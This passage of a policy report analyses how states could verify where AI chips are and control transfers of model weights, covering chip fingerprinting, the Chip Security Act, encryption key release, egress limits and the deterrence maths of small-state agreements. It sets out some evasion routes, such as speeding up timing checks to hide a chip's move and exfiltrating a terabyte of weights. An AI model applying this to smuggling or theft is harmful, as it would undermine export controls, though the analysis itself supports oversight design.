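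Tee and Happel tried to identify chips without a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips, so when many parts of a chip race to update the same counter, the order in which they finish is characteristic of that chip. They used a program to measure this order 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single measurement identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match from two measurements raised this to 100 per cent (confidence interval 98.5 to 100).

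This shows that fingerprints can distinguish a small number of chips, but it did not test location. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could make the program run 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of up to 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel acknowledge that this kind of speed-up is a threat, and that they have not tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or changes in temperature.

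A chip also has to be switched on and connected before it can respond. The rack that Gigabyte traced from Taiwan to Malaysia may never have been switched on there, in which case a landmark would have measured nothing. With a shared register, the agreement could require every chip to respond from its approved site within, say, 30 days of delivery, and inspectors could visit any site where a chip failed to respond.

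### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence that included a form of delay-based location. It used reply times from Nvidia's servers to estimate where chips were, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking into older models.

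Nvidia was slower to accept that governments should require such tools. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Foster adds that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

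In December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software would verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. The announcement makes it hard to claim that tracking is infeasible. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia had not said what would happen to a customer that refused.

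Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The seller would also run the measurements, so a government should want to see the raw reply times and operate some of the landmarks itself.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, notes that both houses still had to pass the defence bill, though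 they have passed one every year for half a century.

The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad. The definition includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as well as devices inside the chip, so the department could choose inspections and require no signal from the chips. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment under which the department would assess the possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend a set.

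Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the word "periodic" does not guarantee surprise visits. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but is right about the wording. The department could still write surprise visits into its regulations.

The Act would help the United States find out where its exports are. Malaysia or Singapore would probably need a separate agreement to see the results. Without one, Malaysia could host thousands of chips that regularly report to Washington and still not know when one left the country. The Act would not give anyone the power to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects.

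### Objections and replies

Critics fear that tracking would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location features would create weaknesses in the systems that depend on the chips. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes a similar argument, and adds that attaching the Chip Security Act to the defence bill has limited debate. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as back doors.

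The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that requires kill switches or other mechanisms that could hinder a chip. This should reassure a buyer who fears that the US government could shut down its data centre. It does not address the concern about software flaws, which can exist regardless of what the bill allows.

The security firm Lava found 32 banned Nvidia chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned Chinese company, through an Nvidia monitoring tool that data centres sometimes leave open to outsiders without a password. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. Careless monitoring exposed suspected smuggling in this case, which suggests a realistic risk that it could also expose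 a lawful operator's equipment to thieves or spies. A location system should therefore respond only to landmarks it can authenticate, and disclose as little as possible.

American technology companies also worry about losing foreign buyers. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published in Dataquest, the industry group ITI warns that allies already have doubts about American technology, though it considers those doubts unfounded. It objects most strongly to one version of the bill's reference to "workload verification methods", because customers do not want to report their computing jobs to the US government. Supporters point out that material from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a requirement that companies prove where chips are, with site audits for data centres that stay offline.

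Buyers would have more reason to trust a system that their own government helped to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also proposes that a chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it was in a permitted area. This would protect privacy but would require much more secure chips than those now on sale. It would be easier to separate location from use in the law, because a customer might agree to disclose where a chip is but not what it is doing.

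Cost is the weakest objection to location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a system at scale would cost more, with under $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the top figure, divided among a million exported chips, is $12.50 per chip per year. Grunewald works at the same institute, so the estimates are not independent, and neither seems to include the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail to respond.

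Nvidia questions whether there is much to investigate, and a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed diversion of less than half of one per cent. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Court cases leave out undiscovered diversions, so the true share is almost certainly higher than Nvidia's figure.

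### Seeing what the chips are doing

None of these methods shows whether the right customer is using a chip that is in the right place. A cloud company's own records of how much computing power it has assigned to each customer are probably the easiest evidence to get. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing these records and expect the audits to be moderately effective. An auditor could compare each customer's total with the limit of 12 million TPP in the US rule of November 2026. The auditor would learn how much computing power the company said it had rented out, but not what the customer used it for.

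Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for chip-hours. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100 chips for a year, or 87.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors can verify what the chips were doing for 95 per cent of that time. In the remaining 4.4 million chip-hours, the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 per cent of full speed, which is below the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. If inspectors could verify only 90 per cent, the chips could exceed that threshold in the unverified time.

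The other 90 or 95 per cent is harder to verify. Rerunning a sample of jobs requires a data centre that both governments trust with confidential code. Power readings reveal less, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use them to recognise training if a government were trying to disguise it, though temporary access to the code might help by providing examples of each kind of job.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting network connections. Chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions in text need to exchange little. Operators could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users but would struggle to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors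 would have to check that nobody had added a cable.

A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips it may connect to. Tampering with its enclosure would destroy the chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still treat it as an open question whether add-on devices could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

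### How ready the methods are

The table combines Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, which are their own judgements and not test results, with the stage that each method has reached.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | High | Established |
| Remote video | Medium | In use in other fields |
| Random recall of chips | High | Proposal |
| Signal delay | High | Prototype and vendor software |
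| Audit of rented computing power | Medium | Proposal |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Not rated | Design |

Avellar and Grunewald expect location checks based on signal delay to be ready within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart think they probably need better protection for keys first. They disagree mostly about who might cheat. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which a method can do even if a skilled attacker could defeat it. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced government is trying to break an agreement.

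If Malaysia's government wanted to stop its own companies from diverting chips, existing keys might be enough, and Malaysian police could investigate any chip that stopped responding. If the exporting state suspected the Malaysian government itself, a correct signature from the right place would be much weaker evidence. The exporting state would have to send inspectors to switch on the machines, even though the Malaysian government would control their visas.

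The sources disagree more about monitoring how chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors, cameras, measurements and reruns could together keep declared sites compliant, because inspectors could always shut down a site they could not verify. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial objections. Scher and Thiergart also think that many agreements could be verified soon with enough political will, but they warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They think physical access can often replace the missing technology. A country that buys 10,000 chips for its banks and hospitals may not accept this, because it would give foreign inspectors a permanent presence at the site and the power to shut it down.

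## Whether model weights can be put under notification or approved-site rules

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A network link carrying 10 gigabits a second can send it in about 13 minutes. Under the OECD waste procedure, an authority has three working days just to acknowledge a notice. Prior notice of a model transfer would depend on the sender's willingness to wait, because the file doesn't pass through customs.

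The transfer also leaves the original where it was, so material accounting cannot reveal it. If an employee sends a duplicate of a registered model abroad, an inspector who visits the data centre the next day will still find the one copy that the register lists. Network traffic may not reveal the transfer either. A 10-gigabit link can carry 108 terabytes a day, so a one-terabyte file would use less than 1 per cent of its daily capacity. The employee could also carry the file out on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

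Controls on chips would do little to stop someone from using the stolen copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the file. Together they have about 206,000 TPP, less than 2 per cent of the licensing threshold in the US remote-access rule of November 2026. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but a small group could run the model for its own use on two servers.

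Most foreign customers don't need a copy of the model weights, because they query the model on the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). But the Bureau of Industry and Security expected in 2025 that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and a bank or ministry may insist that its data stay in the country. Two governments could reasonably ask companies to declare transfers of weights made for these reasons.

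### The American control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a classification, 4E091, for model weights. It covered a model's "parameters", meaning any values learned in training, if training took 10²⁶ operations or more. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 29 days to perform that many operations. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

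The Bureau of Industry and Security chose training compute as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Compute is a convenient measure for developers, who budget it before training starts, but it is hard for inspectors to verify. An inspector can tell from a file of weights how many parameters the model has but not how long the developer trained it, and so would need the developer's records to know whether the control applied.

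The control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If someone released an open model as capable as one trained on 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained on fewer operations would become exempt. A publisher in any country could therefore end the control on an American company's weights without permission from the company or the US government.

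The rule also let users train open models further without coming under the control, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵.

The rules for controlled weights depended on the destination and the recipient's nationality. Companies in 18 allied countries and territories could receive them without a licence, as could those companies' sites in most other countries if they met security conditions. Other recipients faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that the bureau would normally refuse a licence. An American cloud company that met the conditions could therefore have stored a controlled model in Abu Dhabi, but an Emirati company there could not normally have obtained a licence to do the same.

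The control also applied to weights trained abroad on American chips. A French developer that used these chips to train a model above the threshold would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian company. This reached further than an agreement between two states could, but it gave France no part in the licensing decision.

The bureau justified the presumption of denial by arguing that a terrorist organisation with one copy could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that after a single diversion it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading. This argument is sound, and it weakens the case for applying the waste or chip procedures to weights. Those procedures accept some losses because officials can stop the next shipment, but stopping later transfers of weights may do little good after the first loss.

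### Two days before the deadline

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to Pillsbury. Companies would not have had to meet the security conditions for storing weights abroad until January 2026, so developers never had to comply with any part of the control.

ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the department as saying that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Nvidia and other chipmakers had warned that the rule could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI. The European Commission objected that it would treat some EU members as second-tier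 partners. These complaints were mainly about chips and the ranking of countries, and none was that a control on weights could not work.

When the bureau finally repealed the rule in November 2026, it removed 4E091 along with the provision on foreign-trained weights and the exception for allied companies, according to Holland & Knight. Because the bureau had never enforced the rule, Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the repeal as largely a formality. The rule left a detailed legal text but no inspections or penalties from which to judge it.

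Governments can still exert some control over weights by regulating chips. The H200 rule of January 2026 limits who may receive weights trained on licensed chips in China, and the November rule can apply when a data centre's customer is supplying models to a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. Both rules make whoever holds the hardware responsible for complying. The bureau can threaten to withhold the next shipment of chips, but it still has to find out that a copy of the weights has been transferred.

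### Approved recipients under AUKUS

Governments already let approved companies exchange sensitive files without a licence for each one. Since September 2024, US arms export rules have let authorised users in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, send each other many defence goods and much technical data without individual licences (International Traffic in Arms Regulations, section 126.7). Technical data include drawings and design files, which are as easy to copy as model weights.

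American companies qualify if they are registered with the State Department and it has not barred them from the arms trade. Australian and British companies enrol through their own governments, in coordination with the State Department. Both the sender and the recipient must be authorised, and the transfer must be to or within one of the three countries. Some of the most sensitive items, including many missile technologies, are on an excluded technology list and remain under ordinary licensing.

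The sender must record what it sent, to whom, when, how and for what stated purpose, and which person was responsible. It must keep these records for five years and show them to the State Department on request. If a developer sent weights abroad on the same terms, officials could later reconstruct the declared transfer, but they might not know about it when it happened. The record also would not show what the recipient did with the weights.

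The scheme depends on each country's laws to deter recipients from making unauthorised copies. The State Department first had to determine that the partners' export controls were comparable to American ones, and Australia created new criminal offences in 2024 for passing controlled technology to foreigners. Most recipients are also defence contractors, with security staff and a strong interest in winning future contracts. States that wanted a similar scheme for weights would need matching offences before they drew up a list of companies. Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral chip controls, would have to change its policy to join.

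AUKUS is also an unusually easy case, since the three governments have shared intelligence for decades. The exemption is little more than two years old, so its records have had much less time to accumulate errors than the nuclear accounts that GAO audited. The excluded list is also an awkward precedent, because if governments this close hold back their most sensitive technology, they may also hold back the weights of their most capable models, where an agreement would matter most.

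### Identifying the file

Suppose a developer in state A wants to host its one-terabyte model with an approved company in state B. Before sending the file, the developer runs it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The developer gives this string to both governments as the model's fingerprint. When the file arrives, the company in B runs it through the same function. If the two strings match, the company has received the declared file, and neither government needs a copy of the model to confirm this.

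The fingerprint would also help identify a model after a leak. If police in a third country seized a disk and the file on it produced the same string, they could tell A within minutes which model it was, much as Gigabyte matched the serial numbers of a rack in Shanghai to a buyer in Malaysia. But every exact copy has the same fingerprint, so the match would not show who had leaked it. The developer could give each recipient's copy its own fingerprint by making tiny, harmless changes to it, though a careful thief might disguise the source by making more changes.

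Changing a single parameter produces a completely different fingerprint. Engineers often quantise a model, which means rounding its parameters to fewer digits so that it takes less memory. If the company in B rounded the weights from eight bits to four, the file would shrink to half a terabyte and behave much like the original, but its fingerprint would match nothing in the register. The bureau's 2025 rule addressed part of this problem by covering foreign-made weights after fine-tuning or quantisation. An inspector who had both files could compare them statistically and would probably see that they were related, but would first have to find the second file.

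The string also contains no information about what the model can do. A developer could declare a weak model, send it, and later send a stronger one without giving notice. To prevent this, evaluators would have to test the model with the declared fingerprint, and the host would have to show that it was running that same model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data hidden from both. They expect basic versions soon, but doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

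### Approving the host

The most detailed public conditions for hosting model weights abroad are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which was still in the regulations in August 2026. A host had to give the weights the highest level of protection under US federal security standards for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Every year, an accredited outside assessor had to confirm that the host complied with the baseline security rules. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

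The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. This helps verification as well as security, because an inspector looking for the approved copy has a limited set of machines to examine. The host also had to vet anyone who could enter the data centre unescorted, and it had to run a programme to detect disloyal staff. These conditions make theft harder, and the yearly assessment gives evidence that somebody has checked them. Neither the conditions nor the assessment can show that nobody made a copy before the first assessment or between assessments.

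Most of these protections become much weaker if the host government wants the weights. Its police can enter the building, and its courts can order staff to cooperate. The conditions required procedures against the seizure of chips, but a private company cannot hold off a government for long. The company could erase the weights at the first sign of a raid, if local law allowed it. An agreement between A and B would therefore need B's government to promise not to demand access, and A would have to decide whether to believe that promise.

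Public evidence about Microsoft's arrangement with G42 lags far behind the plans. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that a second phase of the deal might include exporting model weights to the UAE. Microsoft had considered keeping the chips and weights in a physically separate part of the data centre, a "vault within a vault". The approval G42 received in July 2026 covers chips and related computing items, but does not settle the terms on which G42 might hold an American developer's weights.

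### Releasing the key

Encryption can again give officials something to count. The developer in A encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the key on its own server. Anyone may copy the encrypted file, because it is useless without the key. When a machine in B wants to run the model, its chips send a signed report that identifies them and the software they have loaded. The server in A checks the report against a list of approved machines and programs, and releases the key only if everything matches.

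Each key release leaves a record in A. If the agreement allows 72 chips in B to run the model and the server has already released keys to 72, the developer can refuse a seventy-third. For weights, this record is the closest equivalent to the ledger that CoCom officials kept for measuring instruments. The developer can also stop issuing keys if B breaks the agreement, although machines that already have the weights in memory could keep running the model until they are restarted.

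Under the general US export rules, sending an unclassified file with strong end-to-end encryption does not normally count as an export, unless the sender means to store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. Handing over the key can count as an export. An agreement could follow the same principle and require notice when a key goes to a new site, instead of each time the encrypted file moves between servers.

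The records show only that a key went to something that could sign like an approved chip, so the risk of stolen chip keys matters as much here as it does for location checks. The weights also have to be decrypted before the chip can calculate with them, and an attacker who could read protected memory would get the whole file. The method doesn't cover copies that existed before encryption. The developer in A keeps such copies, and B cannot verify how many there are or who has taken one.

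### Limiting what can leave

A thief inside an approved data centre still has to get the weights out. The time this takes depends on how much outgoing traffic the thief can use.

| Outgoing rate available to the thief | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years |

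The supplement required hosts to review each interface that gave access to the weights and limit its output to the rate needed for legitimate use. If that rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow API for purposes such as answering questions or fine-tuning. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months would take a rate of about half a megabit a second, or 5.5 gigabytes a day.

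A busy site would exceed that with ordinary text. Ten million answers a day at two kilobytes each make 20 gigabytes. If the operator set the limit at 40 gigabytes to allow for peaks, a thief who could use the other 20 would have the entire model out in 50 days. Somebody therefore also has to check that the data leaving the site consists of answers. The limit works best for a site with few users, such as a ministry running the model for its own staff, where normal traffic might be a few hundred megabytes a day.

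Inspectors could verify such a limit without seeing the weights or the questions. They would need to find every cable leaving the protected machines and confirm that each one passes through the limiting device. Scher and Thiergart have suggested a similar physical check to prevent groups of chips from training together. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a memory card, so the same agreement should also provide for searches at the door and control over storage devices.

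It also would not stop a customer from using the model's answers to train another one. This process, known as distillation, copies some of the model's abilities without copying its weights, so a fingerprint or a key record would not show it. A government worried mainly about abilities would have to monitor who uses the API, which the 2025 rule deliberately left open.

None of these measures would reveal a transfer that the developer and the recipient had agreed to hide. Because there is no national total of copies to check against, the best evidence would probably come from people. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, and say such methods have strong precedent. An agreement could protect employees in both countries who report an undeclared copy. This would work better in a company with thousands of employees than in a small government laboratory where everyone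 shares the secret.

### Whether open models make control pointless

Even the strictest hosting rules achieve little if anyone can download an equally good model. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. In January 2025 it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also thought that publishing weights did more good than harm for now, partly because independent researchers could study the models and small companies could build products such as translation tools.

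Because publication was exempt, a developer that failed to get a licence to send its weights to one hospital in India could lawfully have posted them for the whole world. Few developers would probably do this just to escape a licence, because a company that sells access to a closed model depends on keeping its weights secret. But this commercial incentive would not reassure B if the agreement was supposed to bind both states' developers.

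In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If that is roughly right, controls on a leading model's weights would restrict access to its level of general ability for only about three months. A thirty-day objection period would take up about a third of that time, and a six-month licence review would end after open models had reached the same level.

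Three months may still be worth protecting. If a new model is much better at finding software flaws, its developer can let the makers of operating systems and banking software use it first and repair what they find. A leak in the first week would give attackers the same tool before the repairs were ready. The bureau applied similar reasoning to chips when it set the allowances for approved foreign companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

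An average score also hides differences in the abilities that matter most. A closed model could match the best open model on general benchmarks but be much better at designing pathogens. The 2025 exemption could still have covered its weights because the comparison combined many tests. Two states would do better to compare models on the few dangerous abilities that concern them, although they would then have to agree on the tests and keep the details from leaking.

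The objection is strongest against permanent controls and controls on ordinary models. It is weaker against controls on a short list of the newest models with unusual abilities, because few companies hold them and those companies already want to protect them. Unlike a chip seller, who has already been paid, a developer has a reason to report a breach by its host, because it loses its main asset if the weights leak. A and B could require notice, approved hosting and key records for such a model, and end the requirement once an open model matched it on the agreed tests. They could not control when that happened, because a developer in a third country could publish a matching model at any time.

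## Proposals and theory for agreements among a few states

A third country can undo an agreement between states A and B, whether on chips or model weights, by selling B what A refuses to sell. A and B may therefore both comply with the agreement and still not achieve what they wanted.

### When a small group is enough

If A only wants to know where its own chips are, the agreement must include A, B and the states along the route. Limiting B's total computing power is much harder. A small group can do it if its members control most of the supply and outsiders cannot soon replace it. The members must also detect cheating in time to respond, and a member removed for cheating must lose more than it gained.

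The supply of AI chips is concentrated enough for a small group of states to verify transfers, but only if the right states take part. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean or American. Together, the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could track most of the world's new AI chips from the factory, whereas Singapore and Malaysia could track only the chips that reached them.

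Whether outsiders can replace this supply depends mainly on China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200 chips while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such low demand is surprising if China is that far behind, unless Beijing is limiting its companies' purchases to protect its own chipmakers. Bessent also has an interest in saying that the controls work.

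The chip supply could matter less even if nobody built an alternative. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that export restrictions on compute only delay developers, because better algorithms let them reach dangerous capabilities with fewer chips. An agreement that covers clusters of 10,000 chips this year might have to cover much smaller ones later.

The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink over the course of an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to react. In Gan's example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. Verified safety research, matched on both sides, extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These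 figures depend on the example's assumptions, but shrinking response time matters for chips too, because yearly inspections might be frequent enough when an agreement starts but too infrequent three years later.

Gan adds the condition that the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring costs 60, an agreement worth 500 to country A and 50 to country B fails unless A compensates B.

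### When cheating pays

The usual test of deterrence compares two expected values. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × loss if caught > chance of escape × gain from cheating

Suppose B would gain 100 from an undetected diversion and lose 400 if a detected one ended its place in the agreement. If A detects 20 per cent of such diversions, B's expected loss (0.2 × 400) and expected gain (0.8 × 100) are both 80, so A must detect more than 20 per cent to deter B. In general, the chance of detection must exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

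This is easier to meet than it might seem, at least at declared sites. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors look for 300 chosen at random. Suppose the cheater gains 1 from each diverted chip and loses 400 if caught, however many chips are missing.

| Chips diverted | Detection needed to deter | Chance that the check finds a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% | 26% |
| 100 | 20% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 71% | almost 100% |

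On these figures, a single random check deters all three thefts. A patient owner has a fair chance of selling ten chips unnoticed, but the gain is not worth the risk. The same calculation can't be done for undeclared chips that entered the country in unmarked boxes, because nobody knows the chance of detecting them. Even if A and B agreed on a severe penalty, they would not know whether it deterred undeclared imports.

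The test also assumes that A punishes every breach it detects. A may prefer to keep quiet about a breach by an ally, since it would lose a customer and perhaps a military partner by cutting off supplies. If A punishes only half the breaches it detects and B keeps its gain from the rest, A has to detect more than 40 per cent of diversions instead of 20. If A punishes only one in five, B is no worse off for cheating even if A detects every breach. Such reluctance is common. GAO found, for example, that the United States had never used its right to demand nuclear material back from a partner. A small, automatic first step, such as holding the next consignment until B explains the gap, would require less resolve than expulsion.

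A state caught cheating may also keep what it gained. If B loses the 400 but keeps the 100, A has to detect more than 25 per cent of diversions. This matters most for model weights, because A can ask for chips back but cannot recover a file that B has already copied.

The people who gain from a country's cheating may also differ from those who bear the penalty. A smuggler in Malaysia may keep the whole gain from a diverted rack of chips, while the loss falls on other companies whose loans and chip deliveries stop. Malaysia's government then has good reason to prevent the diversion, but a penalty on the country deters smugglers only if the government passes it on through fines, seizures and prison sentences.

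Innocent mistakes look like cheating. A site that forgets to report its replaced chips will fail some checks. If every failure carried a penalty of 400, a careful government might refuse to join. That penalty should apply when a government refuses to explain a gap, with smaller ones for bad bookkeeping.

### Four published designs

Researchers have published several designs for AI agreements, most of them intended to restrain dangerous development rather than police trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions and backing the certificates with trade limits. The other three designs in the table come from works mainly about how to check what happens to chips.

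| Design | Members | What they declare | Who inspects | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Jurisdictions that meet the standard | How they regulate AI | A certifying body | Limits on trade |
| Scher and Thiergart | Any states, with the US and China as the main example | Chips and the jobs they run | Inspectors or on-chip devices | Left open |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The US and China first, then nearly all states | Chips, and training runs above a threshold | A coalition body, alongside US and Chinese checks | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of the project if needed |
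| Koopmanschap and Barten | Not specified | Existing AI chips, on joining | Inspectors with continuous access | Power cut to chips, then closure of the site |

A certifier would check whether a country's own regulator does its job, rather than visit every data centre. The July 2026 list for the UAE instead approved companies. Certifying a country gives its government a reason to police all its companies, because one company's violations could end the others' access to chips or markets. But the threat of losing access works only if the certifying group includes large suppliers or large markets. If Malaysia and Singapore certified each other, for example, it would have little effect on other countries.

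*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. This would give states that make no chips some influence. It would also require inspectors to judge how a foreign AI system behaves, which is much harder than counting hardware.

A group of peer states could act as the certifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose member states agree on common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Members of a similar group for compute could share information and align their rules without a formal treaty. The paper notes that the analogy is imperfect because financial rules operate through banks, while a company that runs chips in its own building uses no intermediary.

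Scher and Thiergart's survey comes closest of the four to describing something two states could start now. They ask readers to imagine the United States and China verifying each other's compliance, and say that physical inspections could begin immediately if the host state gave access. The survey deliberately leaves out enforcement, so two governments that adopted its methods would still have to decide how to respond to a violation, such as a missing rack of chips.

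The draft agreement on superintelligence would need nearly every country to join. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The United States and China would form an executive council that could later admit others. According to the draft, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably fail within a couple of years as the next country caught up.

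The draft would also ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, they would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden group of that size could therefore do work that should have been monitored, but could not by itself finish a prohibited run in a useful time. By comparison, a Chinese company can rent about 47 times as many H100s before reaching the threshold in the US remote-access rule. To enforce the 16-chip limit, two states would have to persuade every other state to count chips in very small lots.

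Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier proposals, including the draft agreement. Seven call for on-site inspectors, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. These are the wrong priorities for dealing with transfers, because inspectors at declared sites would have missed both the rack that reached Shanghai and a Chinese customer renting chips in a non-member's data centre.

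A few supplier states could track new chips from the factory, but finding existing chips would take many more states because those chips are already spread out. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular owner. It attributed about 1.1 million of them to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. A supplier group could not search for these chips without the consent of the countries where they are located.

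*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that signed reports from chips do little for a regulator that has to verify them alone, but help states trust each other once several recognise each other's reports. The first claim seems too strong, since the United States could use signed location reports from the chips it exports without any help. The second is right, because if Malaysia and the United States each accepted reports the other had verified, neither would need to repeat the other's work.

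### What the United States and China have agreed

None of these designs resembles what the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have discussed. Days before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). President Trump then posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

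The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a promise of a bilateral communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

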